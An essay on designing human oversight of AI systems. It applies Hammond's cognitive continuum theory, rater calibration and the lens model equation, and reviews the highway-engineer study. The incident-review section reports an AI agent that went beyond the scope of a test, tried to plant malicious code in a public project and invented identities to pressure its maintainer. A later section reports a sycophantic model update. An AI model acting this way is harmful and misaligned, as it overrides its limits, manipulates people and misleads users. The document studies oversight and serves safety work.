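# Designing AI oversight tasks that elicit the right mode of human reasoning

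## Human judgement in AI oversight, and what counts as judging well

AI oversight means checking what an AI system does and correcting it when it goes wrong. Software now does much of the routine checking, but people still decide what counts as a fault. Developers use those decisions to train a system, repair it or hold back its release. An overseer is a person who judges an AI system's behaviour in this way.

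The design of an oversight task affects how the overseer thinks. A grader with ten seconds and two buttons will probably go by an overall impression. The same grader, given a checklist and a box for reasons, will probably work through the points in turn. Either way of thinking can produce good or bad judgements, depending on the problem.

### Three oversight tasks

Red-teaming means probing an AI system to find harmful or faulty behaviour. Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot to refuse help with biological weapons. The red-teamer gets a chat window and a short brief naming the forbidden behaviour, and writes messages meant to elicit it, perhaps a direct request and then the same request framed as fiction. After each reply, the red-teamer has to judge whether the chatbot showed the forbidden behaviour and what to try next. The developer then uses the transcripts, which show which attempts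 succeeded, to repair the safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, does this kind of work. *Reflections on AISI*, a staff member's account, says the institute can concentrate on breaking defences where developers already agree on the threat and have safeguards in place.

Output grading is more repetitive. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. Raters saw one item at a time, answered it, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale from "not at all confident" to "completely confident". On some items they judged the safety of a plan that an AI system might carry out, and on others they chose the better of two replies in a conversation. The researchers took the most common answer among three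 raters as the committee's verdict.

Shi and colleagues wanted to measure the raters, but developers mostly collect such grades to train models. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts the model to produce more of what raters prefer, so the model also learns any mistake that raters make consistently.

Incident review starts after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, AISI was testing AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) on a simulated hacking challenge. Its security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how staff then reviewed all 122 runs of the test, using automated scans and expert reading of the transcripts. They found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious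 code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

The reviewers also had to explain why this happened. One possible cause was an error in the task prompt, which in some runs led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. The reviewers concluded that this could not be the whole explanation, because the agent behaved the same way in other runs where it had all the instructions it needed. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests while it acted on the findings. By October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened agents' internet access, introduced live monitoring, reassessed the design of its tests and resumed most of the paused tests.

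A reviewer can reason only from the records that were kept, so *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what an incident report should contain and what developers should keep for investigators. Useful records include an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.

### Intuition and analysis

Intuition is fast judgement that combines many cues at once, with the judge barely aware of how. A cue is information that someone uses to infer something they cannot see directly, as when a grader takes an answer's length as a sign of its quality. You use intuition when you can tell from a friend's voice on the telephone that something is wrong. Analysis is slow, deliberate judgement that follows steps the judge can state, as when you check a restaurant bill. Most judgements mix the two, and the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's cognitive continuum theory places them along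 a line between these extremes.

Intuition and analysis both played a part in OpenAI's review of an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, in the spring of 2025. Some of its expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. This was an intuitive judgement, based on an overall impression from talking with the model at length. Some of their concern was about its tone and style, though, and none of the hands-on testing had flagged the real fault. The people deciding on release relied on analysis that anyone could have retraced. They concluded that the update was fit to launch because evaluation scores generally looked good and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version.

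The update was markedly sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI withdrew it within days and called the launch the wrong decision. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, estimated that hundreds of signals were available before release. But none of OpenAI's deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, so careful reasoning from the scores could not have revealed the problem.

This one case doesn't show that overseers should trust their feelings. It became well known because the testers' unease proved justified, and nobody publishes reviews of the times testers felt uneasy about a model that was fine. To compare the two modes fairly, we need to count hits and false alarms for each, which requires an agreed measure of judging well.

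### Four measures of good judgement

Accuracy is the share of judgements that match the right answer. Agreement is how often different raters give the same answer to the same item. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgements that are right. A well-calibrated rater is correct on about 80% of the judgements they make with 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence ratings separate right judgements from wrong ones.

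Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. A rater who gets 70 items out of 100 right and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from the ratings which 30 items need a second look. A second rater who gets the same 70 right, and reports 95% confidence on those and 90% on the other 30, is badly overconfident but discriminates perfectly. The second rater's numbers are much more useful for deciding which items to pass to a colleague, though the first rater's are better for estimating how many faults have slipped through.

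AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda includes the question of whether developers could improve training by giving more weight to confident ratings. Weighting one rater's answers by confidence can help only if that confidence discriminates between the rater's right and wrong answers, and improving calibration does not guarantee this. When Shi and colleagues rescaled confidence scores to be closer to the true success rates, the scores did not necessarily become more useful for identifying errors.

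Agreement is the easiest of the four to measure, since nobody needs to know the right answer, but it is also the easiest to over-interpret. Suppose three raters answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right on about 78% of items. But if all three make the same mistakes because they treat a confident tone as a sign of truth, they agree on every item and the majority is still right on only 70%. On items that are hard enough to mislead most people, voting lowers accuracy. For example, if each rater is right only 40% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 35% of the time.

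Shi and colleagues tested how well agreement within human committees distinguishes correct verdicts from wrong ones. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.64, meaning that a randomly chosen correct verdict had a 64% chance of scoring higher on agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect signal 1. A split committee is therefore some reason to recheck the verdict, but unanimity is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

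### When nobody has the right answer

Accuracy is what overseers ultimately want, but it is the hardest of the four to measure because much of oversight has no known correct answers to check against. AISI's agenda gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell, just from reading it, whether or how it will run. The code still has a definite quality, which someone could in principle discover.

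*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats this as a problem of partial observation. If an output's quality depends on facts the rater never sees, even a careful rater can't work out the right grade from what is shown. A rater who has the full record but only a minute to read it has much the same problem. The problem is worst in open-ended research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which considers AI agents doing safety research, concludes that human approval does not indicate correctness on such hard-to-supervise tasks. An over-optimistic safety assessment could then lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone caught the error.

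Questions of value raise a different difficulty because people's views partly determine the right answer. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues suggest that an action no human would endorse, even under the best conditions for judging, is by definition out of line with human values. A particular person can still misjudge what their own values imply if they are hurried or poorly informed. On this view, a rater can be wrong about a question of value, but showing this requires evidence of what people would say under better conditions, which is hard to get.

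Researchers work around the missing answer in several ways. The most common is to use questions that experts have already settled. Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate and came from experts or curated keys. Another approach is to plant a flaw, for example in a piece of code, and count how many reviewers find it. Researchers can also create outputs that differ in quality, for instance by degrading a good answer in a known way, and check whether graders prefer the better version.

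All of these methods make accuracy measurable by narrowing the problem. Experts can write an answer key only for questions they can settle, but oversight is most needed where they can't. Planted faults and built-in differences in quality are limited to those a researcher thought of. Dataset selection narrows the problem further. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty candidate datasets and, because they wanted tasks on which models still erred, required a screening model to score below 70%. They excluded one test of detecting hidden backdoors in code because the model already scored 95.8%. A rater's accuracy on the remaining items can't safely be generalized to oversight as a whole.

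Even with a good answer key, the answer format can distort the score without affecting anyone's judgement. One of the datasets asked for four true-or-false verdicts per item, and the scoring program at first accepted only one way of writing them. It silently discarded 25.8% of the ratings from people working unaided, who typed freely, and 0.08% from people in one AI-assisted condition, where the interface limited what they could enter. The researchers found that this loss alone explained most of the apparent benefit of that assistance on the dataset, and the same problem can affect any comparison of two task formats.

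### Bottlenecks in human supervision

Interest in these questions has grown as AI systems have taken on longer and more independent work. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

The fullest statement of the human side of the problem comes from the same institute. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), argue that human judgement enters at every stage of making a model behave as people want, from choosing the training data to auditing the finished system, and that its cognitive and social properties remain "strikingly under-examined". They name five bottlenecks that hold human supervisors back:

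- judgements are biased and shift with the context
- people hold different values and dispute them
- a person can attend to only so much, and get through only so many items
- people are limited in counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would have happened if things had been different
- overseers can verify only what their own expertise lets them check

Oversight tasks place different demands on human judgement. The reviewers of AISI's July incident needed counterfactual reasoning to work out what the agent would have done with a correctly written prompt. A rater who cannot tell whether code will run lacks the expertise to verify it. Auditors lose attention when they watch a stream of activity that is nearly all fine, waiting for a rare failure. Redesigning a form will not settle a dispute over values or teach a rater to program, but it is more likely to help with bias and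 attention, which depend heavily on what overseers see and how long they have to look at it.

Psychologists have studied such effects for decades. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, gives the example of anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen skews their own estimate. The proposal adds that researchers have rarely applied this research to grading open-ended text, and asks what human feedback actually measures.

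Even basic questions remain open, such as AISI's question of whether giving raters more time to reflect helps or hurts. The answer depends partly on quantity, since a rater who takes twice as long per item supplies half as many grades for training, and partly on psychology. AISI's agenda notes that the best policy is to decide quickly on both very easy and very hard choices, because the easy ones do not need more thought and the very hard ones gain too little from it. It leaves open whether people do this when they judge AI outputs.

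There is some reason to doubt that an overseer who has put more work into an item, and feels surer of it, is more likely to be right. In the main experiment of *Confirmation bias* (2026), participants checked an AI system's answers by searching online, and afterwards they were more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong. Searching differs from reflecting, so this result does not answer AISI's question.

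## Cognitive continuum theory: how task properties draw out intuition or analysis

According to cognitive continuum theory, whether more thought helps an overseer depends on the task. Kenneth Hammond developed the theory at the University of Colorado, largely in technical reports of the 1980s. He argued that a task's properties influence where a person's thinking falls on the continuum from intuition to analysis, and that people judge best when their thinking suits the task. The second claim is the contentious one, because it implies that careful step-by-step reasoning can make a judgement worse.

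### Roots in Brunswik's study of perception

Hammond started from the work of Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception. Suppose you want to know how far away a hill is. You can't see distance directly, so you infer it from cues such as the sharpness of the hill's outline and the apparent size of its trees. No single cue is reliable (haze makes everything look farther off), but the cues overlap, so when one fails you can rely on another. Brunswik thought perception combines many such cues quickly, without the perceiver knowing how.

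In *The Integration of Research in Judgment and Decision Theory*, Hammond (1980) recounts that Brunswik compared explicit reasoning to trains switching at a junction. Every track is well laid, but one wrong switch sends a train to a completely different place. Reasoning therefore tends to be either exact or badly wrong, while perception is seldom either.

Brunswik also suggested how to model a judgement that the judge can't explain. In 1918 the psychologist Edward Thorndike had likened an intuitive judge of character to a device that performs multiple correlation, a statistical method for finding the weighted sum of several quantities that best predicts another. If a grader scores two hundred answers, a researcher can record each answer's length, tone and number of errors, then find the weights that best reproduce the grader's scores. This works even if the grader is unaware of using any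 weights.

Brunswik distrusted demonstrations built around a single misleading cue. A famous example is the Ames room, which looks rectangular from one viewing point but is badly distorted. In 1955 the psychologist Hadley Cantril showed it to President Eisenhower, who tried to swat a painted fly with a long wand and missed all three times. The room shows that perception can fail, but not how often it fails in ordinary rooms. A test of overseers would have the same defect if it included only confident-sounding answers that contained errors.

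Above all, Brunswik wanted psychologists to study tasks as closely as minds. Hammond (1986), in *A Theoretically Based Review of Theory and Research*, complained that they had not. He wrote that "the name of the researcher is the best clue" to what a study of judgement would find, since each researcher kept returning to one favourite kind of task. Some set probability puzzles with a provable answer and found that intuition went wrong. Others asked for ratings of people or objects and found that judges averaged the information quite sensibly. Hammond suggested that these groups had been studying different parts of the same continuum.

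### The two ends of the line, and the middle

Hammond expected intuition to be inconsistent, so a grader who sees the same answer twice may give it two different scores. He called consistency in applying one's own policy "cognitive control". It is low in intuition and high in analysis, which uses a rule made for the particular task.

In Hammond's account, intuition combines cues by something close to a weighted average. He expected this because an average still works fairly well when the weights are somewhat wrong. For example, if good answers tend to be both accurate and clear, a grader who gives clarity too much weight and accuracy too little will still rank most answers in roughly the right order.

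Hammond called the mixture of intuition and analysis quasirationality, and thought it was the most common kind of thinking. Someone who makes a quasirational judgement can defend it up to a point, but can't retrace all the reasoning behind it. Rubric scoring, or grading one output against criteria fixed in advance, is usually quasirational. The grader works through the list of criteria step by step, but still relies on an impression to decide whether a reply is "respectful".

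The idea resembles Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, the theory that people settle for good-enough answers because they cannot calculate the best one. Simon presented this mainly as a consequence of human limits. James March, an organisation theorist, thought such behaviour might sometimes be more intelligent than calculation, and Hammond agreed.

People also move along the continuum as they work. When a quick answer fails, they try to reason the problem out, and when reasoning gets stuck, they start guessing. Hammond (1988), in *Judgement and Decision Making in Dynamic Tasks*, adds that in a changing situation the task itself can cause this movement. He describes an operator reading instruments one at a time, with enough time to anticipate the normal values. Then several instruments show unexpected values and the operator has to respond immediately. Hammond predicts a shift towards intuition,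 after which the operator may be unable to explain the response. A person monitoring a live AI agent could make the same shift at the start of an incident, which is when investigators would most want a record of the reasoning.

The same report also distinguishes between looking for a familiar pattern and working out how one quantity depends on another, and says a person does only one of these at a time. Having to explain events coherently encourages people to look for a pattern. Hammond warns that when events fit no pattern they know, and their thinking becomes more intuitive, people will judge cause mainly by closeness in time and place. An incident reviewer in that position might blame whichever change happened just before the failure, though the timing could be a coincidence.

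### Which properties induce which mode

Hammond lists eleven task properties and says which state of each induces intuition and which induces analysis. Eight of them are easy to apply to oversight.

| Task property | State that induces intuition | State that induces analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cues | More than about five | Few |
| Display of cues | All at once | One after another |
| Measurement of cues | By eye or ear | By instrument or another reliable method |
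| Redundancy among cues | High, so that cues overlap | Low, so that each cue adds something separate |
| Decomposition of the task | Low: the judge faces it whole | High: it comes already divided into parts |
| Rule for combining the cues | Unavailable | Available |
| Certainty in the task | Low | High |
| Time | Brief | Long |

The other three concern the cues' values and how they relate to the right answer. Cues induce intuition when they vary continuously, relate linearly to the answer and deserve similar weights, and analysis when they take only a few values, relate nonlinearly to the answer and deserve very different weights.

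The reasons behind the list are mostly practical. Someone who sees a dozen overlapping cues at once cannot hold eleven constant to find out what the twelfth contributes. Someone who has to judge each cue by eye will get a slightly different estimate each time, which makes the final judgement inconsistent. Yes-or-no cues need more care than continuous ones because misreading one can reverse the conclusion, whereas a small error on a continuous cue changes little.

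The availability of a rule may matter most, since extra time helps a judge little without one. In 1976 Leonard Adelman, Dorothy Deane and Hammond compared four road experts' judgements of the same 50 roads. The experts knew a standard calculation for how much traffic a road could carry, and on that question they agreed closely with one another and with themselves. Hammond reports that agreement dropped markedly when they judged how safe each road was, for which they knew no such calculation.

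Two oversight tasks fall near opposite ends of the table. A tester who chats with a new model for an hour to see whether anything seems wrong faces many overlapping cues, judges them by impression and has no rule for combining them. A reviewer who checks an agent's logged actions against a list of permitted ones has few cues, reads them in order and has a written rule to follow.

A task's position also depends on who is doing it. Chess masters see a familiar arrangement of pieces as one unit where a beginner sees many, so a display may have many cues for a novice but only two for an expert. Hammond recommended establishing in advance what each judge knows, because a researcher who decides afterwards how many cues the judge saw can explain any result. Because their knowledge differs, a safety researcher and a crowdworker who grade the same output on the same form may be doing different tasks.

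A more serious gap is that the theory doesn't specify how much each property matters. In *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition*, Hammond, Hamm and colleagues (1984) scored tasks by simply adding up measures of eight properties, because they didn't know the properties' relative power. Hammond conceded that neither his theory nor any other could predict the combined effect of several properties.

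This matters for oversight because many common formats mix properties from the two columns. For the grader with ten seconds and two buttons, the time limit should induce intuition, but Hammond's 1986 tables list having few possible responses as analysis-inducing. The time limit probably has the larger effect, though that is a guess and not part of the theory. Comparative judgement, where the grader chooses the better of two outputs as wholes, is also mixed, because it allows only two answers but two long texts side by side present very many cues at once.

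### Why tasks "induce" a mode

Hammond chose the word "induce" because tasks make one mode easier without forcing people to use it. People still make hasty guesses from tables of numbers and spend hours analysing pictures. A grader may stick with a first impression despite having an hour to spare, or may have only ten seconds and apply a memorised rule, such as failing any answer that contains an invented citation.

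Nobody can tell how an overseer is thinking from the design of the form alone. A box for reasons may prompt analysis, or the overseer may form the same first impression and write a justification afterwards. Finding out which happened requires measuring the overseer's thinking separately, for example through its speed, its consistency on repeated items and the pattern of its errors. Separate measurement also keeps the theory from being circular, because if researchers called every judgement on an analysis-inducing task analytical, the prediction that such tasks induce analysis could never fail.

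### Surface and depth

A task's depth is how its cues relate to the right answer, and its surface is how those cues are displayed. A logic problem always has analytical depth, since valid steps lead to one answer. But a teacher can present it in formal symbols, in ordinary language, as a diagram or as a picture, and each display induces more intuition than the one before. Judging a painting's beauty has intuitive depth, but a critic can give the task a more analytical surface by describing the painting in words or diagramming its composition.

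Hammond and colleagues call a task's surface and depth congruent when they induce the same mode of reasoning. Checking whether an agent contacted a forbidden server has analytical depth, because one log entry settles it. A table of connections would be a congruent display for this task, but a video of the agent's screen would be incongruent. Judging whether a chatbot flatters its users has more intuitive depth, because there are many overlapping signs and no agreed formula for combining them. Showing the reviewer whole conversations would be congruent with that depth, while showing a dashboard of scores would not.

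A task's surface matters to designers because they can usually change it, while the problem determines its depth. Hammond thought engineers chose displays more or less arbitrarily, partly because nobody knew exactly how displays affected thinking. In one surprising result he cites, from a 1984 study by Stock and Watson, accountants rated bonds more accurately from schematic faces, whose features represented financial figures, than from the figures themselves.

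Translating between displays can also be harder in one direction. In 1987 Cynthia Lusk, Thomas Stewart and Hammond found that expert meteorologists could easily sketch a storm's development from six numbers, but had much more trouble deriving numbers from images of storms. If the same is true of AI oversight, an overseer with a vivid picture of how an agent behaves may still struggle to turn it into a numerical estimate of risk.

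### Inducement, congruence and correspondence

The theory makes several predictions that are easy to confuse. One of them, inducement, is that a task's position on the continuum from intuition to analysis will influence where the judge's thinking falls on it. Inducement implies nothing about whether the judge will get the answer right, so a rubric might reliably make graders think analytically and still make them less accurate.

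The judge's mode of reasoning should be easiest to predict when a task's surface and depth are congruent, meaning that both induce the same mode. When they conflict, the judge should reason in a mode somewhere between the two. Hammond and colleagues also expected performance to be best when surface and depth were congruent.

Correspondence is the match between the judge's mode of reasoning and the mode the task calls for. Hammond predicted that judges would be more accurate when the two matched. This is common sense for analytical tasks, but it also means that on intuitive tasks, someone who goes by overall impression should be more accurate than someone who reasons step by step, which Hammond acknowledged "defies common sense". He and his colleagues designed a study of highway engineers to test all these predictions.

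They thought earlier research had made analysis look superior because most studies compared people's quick judgements with the output of a formal model, such as Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. If the model defines the right answer, intuition can at best match it. The model is also given all the correct information and makes no arithmetic errors, unlike a person trying to apply it. A fair comparison needs the same person to judge both intuitively and analytically, with an independent fact to check both judgements against. A study of AI grading that used rubric scores as its answer key would repeat the mistake, because no other grading method could score higher than the rubric.

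Hammond's reports are unclear about whether correspondence means that the judge's mode should match the whole task, including its display, or only the task's depth. The difference matters when surface and depth conflict. If a developer presents a question about flattery as a dashboard of scores, a reviewer who reasons carefully from the scores matches the display but not the underlying problem. The second reading is more useful to a designer because it suggests working out what kind of problem the overseer faces and then choosing a display to suit it.

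On either reading, a person can be too intuitive or too analytical for a task. Psychologists had concentrated on people who guess when they should calculate, but Hammond thought the opposite mistake was at least as dangerous. He said its best-known symbol was the analytical approach attributed, "fairly or not", to American policy makers in the Vietnam War.

### Many small errors or a few large ones

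Hammond took from Brunswik the prediction that intuitive errors follow a bell curve, with many small misses and few big ones, while analytical errors are rare but large. One of the highway engineers, for example, meant to give minor factors a weight of .08 in his formula but wrote .8, so the factors he considered least important counted the most.

Which pattern is worse depends on how much harm a large error would do. Suppose two graders each give 100 answers a score out of ten. One is off by a single point every time. The other is right on 95 answers and off by eight points on the remaining five. The second grader's average error is 0.4 points, less than half the first grader's. But if an error of more than three points could let a dangerous model through, the second grader is worse, because only that grader makes errors that large.

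The remedies differ as well. If several graders make small, independent errors of impression, averaging their scores will cancel much of the error, but it won't fix a mistake in a rubric they all share. Because the rubric is written down, though, someone can inspect it, find a misplaced decimal point, and correct every affected score. An impression leaves no written steps to check.

The theory is less helpful on confidence. Hammond and colleagues expected intuitive judges to trust their answers but not their method, and analytical judges to do the reverse. The 1988 report contains the same prediction. Between these two statements, however, Hammond predicted low confidence in intuitive judgements. A developer therefore can't rely on the theory to tell whether a grader's stated confidence is likely to be too high or too low.

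### The lens model equation

To separate what judges know from how consistently they use it, Hammond's group used the lens model equation. Ledyard Tucker gave it its standard form in 1964, building on work by Hammond and others:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Suppose a grader scores several hundred answers that experts have already scored, and a researcher records the same cues for every answer. The researcher finds the weighted sum of cues that best predicts the experts' scores, and another that best predicts the grader's. The terms then mean the following:

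- r is achievement, the correlation between the grader's scores and the experts' scores.
- Re is how well the first weighted sum predicts the experts' scores. It reflects how predictable the task is from the recorded cues.
- Rs is how well the second weighted sum predicts the grader's own scores. Hammond's group treated it as a measure of consistency.
- G is the correlation between the two sums' predictions. It is high when the grader weights the cues roughly as they deserve, so it serves as a measure of knowledge.
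- C is the correlation between the parts of the two sets of scores that the weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive when the grader picks up something real that the sums miss.

Achievement differs from accuracy because a grader who marks every answer two points too high can still have a perfect correlation with the experts.

For example, a grader might have good knowledge (G = 0.9) of a fairly predictable task (Re = 0.9) but pick up nothing beyond the recorded cues (C = 0), which makes the second half of the equation zero. If the grader works by impression and is only moderately consistent (Rs = 0.7), achievement is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.57. If a rubric makes the same grader perfectly consistent without changing the weights, achievement rises to 0.81.

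But a rubric also fixes the weights. If its author misjudges what matters and G falls to 0.4, achievement is only 0.36, even though the grader applies the rubric perfectly. A rubric does better than an inconsistent grader as long as G stays above 0.63, so it can miss much of the grader's tacit knowledge and still be an improvement.

A rule can also lower achievement by removing the second half of the equation, which is the contribution of unrecorded cues. Suppose the recorded cues predict quality less well (Re = 0.6) and the grader does notice something they leave out (C = 0.5). With G still at 0.9 and Rs at 0.7, the recorded cues contribute 0.38 to achievement and the unrecorded ones 0.29, for a total of about 0.66. A grader who mechanically applies the weighted sum has an Rs of 1, which makes the second half zero. Achievement falls to 0.54, even though the rule's weights are just as good.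 A developer would face this situation if experienced graders could sense a fault missing from the rubric.

A low Rs can result from a strict rule as well as from inconsistency. If a grader always fails answers with invented citations, however good they are otherwise, a weighted sum will predict the grades poorly. Hammond and colleagues accepted Rs as an approximation because their judges rarely judged this way. Showing graders some items twice tests consistency more directly.

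### One process, two systems or a continuum

Many psychologists think that intuition and analysis differ in kind. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich defend this view in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013). They argue that Type 1 processes run automatically, while Type 2 processes need working memory, the small store that holds information while people use it, and allow people to reason about hypothetical situations. Type 1 processes produce a fast answer, which stands unless Type 2 thinking overrides it. Evans and Stanovich accept that people deliberate more or less carefully, but they treat this as variation within Type 2 thinking and still hold that the two types differ in kind.

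Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer take nearly the opposite position in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles* (2011). They argue that both kinds of judgement follow rules, often the same ones. For example, a fielder can catch a high ball by running so that the angle of gaze stays constant. Most players do this without being able to describe it, but a coach could teach it explicitly. On this view, speed and awareness reveal little about which rule a person is using or whether it suits the problem.

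These theories lead to different expectations about task design. Suppose graders tend to prefer longer answers, and a developer raises the time limit from ten seconds to two minutes. On Hammond's theory, every grader's thinking should shift somewhat towards analysis. The size of the shift should also depend on the display, the number of cues and whether a rule is available. The graders' judgements should improve only if analysis suits the underlying problem.

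Evans and Stanovich's view suggests a less consistent result, with graders overriding their first impression on some items and keeping it on others. More time would help only graders who suspected their first answer and knew a better way to check it, so the developer should also warn them about length and avoid giving them other things to keep in mind.

In *Advancing Theorizing about Fast-and-Slow Thinking* (2023), Wim De Neys revises the two-systems view. He argues that people often have several intuitions at once, some logically sound, and start to deliberate when competing intuitions are about equally strong. If all of a grader's intuitions favour the longer answer, the grader may not use the extra minutes. Showing the grader a good reason to prefer the shorter answer could help more, because it creates the conflict that triggers deliberation.

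If Kruglanski and Gigerenzer are right, giving graders more time should change little by itself. A grader who treats length as a sign of quality can apply that rule in two minutes as easily as in ten seconds, and then write "more thorough" as the reason. The developer would do better to suggest a different rule, such as asking whether the answer would lose anything if it were half as long.

Hammond's evidence doesn't clearly favour a continuum over the alternatives. He placed judges on the continuum by measuring their performance over many items. A middling score could mean that they mixed intuition and analysis in each judgement, or equally that they used intuition on half the items and analysis on the other half, as a two-systems theorist would expect. His results with engineers also give some support to the single-process view. When asked to write a formula for a road's beauty, most of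 the engineers added up factors, much as intuition is supposed to do.

Data on individual items could help to show whether graders using a partly structured rubric blend intuition and analysis or switch between them. If they blend the two, their response times and errors should cluster around intermediate values. If they switch, there should be two clusters, one of quick answers with modest errors and another of slow answers that are mostly exact but occasionally far off. Such data still might not settle the question. *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking* (De Neys, 2021) argues that no existing evidence can decide between one process and two, and that psychologists would learn more by asking what makes people start and stop deliberating.

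## Laboratory tests of the theory

Experiments can test whether changing a task changes how people think (inducement) and whether people judge better when their thinking suits the task (correspondence). These questions matter most to a designer, and answering them doesn't require settling whether thinking is one process or two. The fullest test of both is the study of highway engineers that Hammond and colleagues reported in 1984. It supports inducement reasonably well. Its support for correspondence is weaker than its published summary suggests, and later experiments have added little.

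### Forty roads and nine conditions

The researchers recruited 21 highway engineers, each of whom gave about 20 hours. The engineers judged the same 40 stretches of two-lane rural road in Colorado for beauty, safety and traffic capacity. The researchers expected capacity to call for analysis, because engineers have a standard calculation for it, and beauty to call for intuition, because they have no such calculation for it. They expected safety to fall in between, because engineers agree that features such as lane width matter but have no accepted formula for combining them.

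Each quality had its own answer key. For beauty, 91 members of the public judged the roads from film strips, slides or photocopied frames, and the researchers derived one score per road from their judgements. For safety, the key was the number of accidents per vehicle mile over seven years. For capacity, it was a value calculated using a standard engineering manual. A formula therefore still defined the right answer for capacity, although Hammond's group wanted to move away from studies in which a formal model does so.

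The engineers judged each quality from three displays. A film strip showed a road in about 100 frames, and the engineer rated the road from 1 to 10. A bar graph showed eight to ten features of the road instead of pictures, such as lane width and intersections per mile. In the formula condition, each engineer wrote an equation for calculating the quality from the same features. That equation was used to calculate the answers for all 40 roads, so the engineers did not judge them individually. Every engineer worked under all nine combinations of quality and display.

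Most of the engineers spent about 51 minutes on their formulas. They spent an average of 64 seconds on each film strip and only 19 seconds on each bar graph. The researchers intended the film strips to induce the most intuition, so haste can't explain any extra intuition the film strips produced.

### Scoring the tasks and the thinking

To test inducement, the researchers needed to score how strongly each condition should induce analysis and how analytically each engineer actually thought.

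The first number, the task index, is the sum of scores for eight properties: how many cues there are, how much they overlap, how reliably they are measured, how far the task is already divided into parts, whether the judge has a rule for combining the cues, how nonlinear the best rule is, how unequal its weights are, and how certain the right answer is. A higher total means the condition should induce more analysis.

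| Quality judged | Film strip | Bar graph | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 1.84 | 3.53 | 4.09 |
| Safety | 5.38 | 6.90 | 7.47 |
| Capacity | 6.96 | 8.56 | 9.13 |

Some of these scores look odd. Judging capacity from a film strip counts as slightly more analytical than judging safety from a bar graph. The index doesn't include time, and bar graphs and formulas differ by only about half a point, although the bar graph task involves a 19-second judgement and the formula task involves most of an hour of algebra.

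The cognition index combines four signs of analysis in the engineer's own performance:

- consistency in applying a policy
- judgements that a nonlinear model predicts better than a weighted sum does
- errors that are mostly tiny but occasionally huge
- more confidence in the method than in the answers

The researchers rescaled each measure separately for each engineer before adding the measures together. The index can therefore show that an engineer was more analytical with bar graphs than with film strips, but not that he was more analytical than a colleague.

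### How far the task changed the engineers' thinking

The researchers correlated the two indices across the nine conditions for each engineer. The correlation was positive for 19 of the 21 engineers and averaged .51. In a simpler check, when the engineers judged beauty, 17 of the 21 had at least two of the three pairs of displays in the predicted order, compared with about half expected by chance.

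Changing the display shifted the engineers' thinking about as much as changing the depth of the problem. Moving from film strips to formulas raised the average score on the task index by 2.2 points, and each of those points went with a rise of .60 on the cognition index, for a total shift of about 1.3 points. Moving from beauty to capacity raised the task score by 5.1 points, but each point went with a rise of only .24, for a total shift of about 1.2. For someone designing an oversight task, this means that a change of display can have a substantial effect even when the problem stays the same.

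The study also offers evidence about formats that mix intuitive and analytical properties. People might start to analyse only when every property is analytical, or a single analytical property might be enough. Neither rule predicted the engineers' thinking noticeably better than adding the effects of display and depth. This suggests that mixed formats usually produce mixed thinking, though nine conditions are too few to rule out exceptions.

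The order of the tasks probably exaggerates the effect of display. Every engineer saw the film strips first, the bar graphs at least a week later and the formula task last. The researchers chose this order because earlier work had found that explicit analysis affects later intuitive judgements, but not the reverse. Their reason was sensible, but practice and familiarity with the problem could account for some of the shift towards analysis.

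The other difficulty is that a formula always gives the same answer for the same road, so the researchers measured consistency in the formula condition by comparing the formula an engineer wrote with the one he had intended to write. Anyone who made no slips got a perfect score, so writing a formula raised the cognition index almost by definition. The comparison between film strips and bar graphs doesn't have this problem.

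### When formulas did worse

The study's most quoted finding is that analysis was often less accurate than less analytical judgment. On capacity, 11 of 20 engineers were more accurate with film strips or bar graphs than with their own formula, as were 11 of 21 on safety but only 3 of 21 on beauty.

These counts are weaker evidence for intuition than they look, because they compare each engineer's formula with the better of that engineer's two other attempts. If all three displays were equally good, about 14 of the 21 engineers would do better with one of the other displays than with the formula. The actual numbers were lower than that for all three qualities. The study shows that an expert's analysis can be less accurate than the same expert's impression, but it gives no reason to think that formulas were the worst choice for the group.

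Some formulas failed because of simple slips. One engineer began by giving all ten safety features a weight of .10. He then raised the important ones to .12 and meant to lower the minor ones to .08, but wrote .8 instead. His formula's answers had almost no correlation with the roads' accident rates (.07), and its average error was 44 on a scale he had intended to run from 0 to 32.

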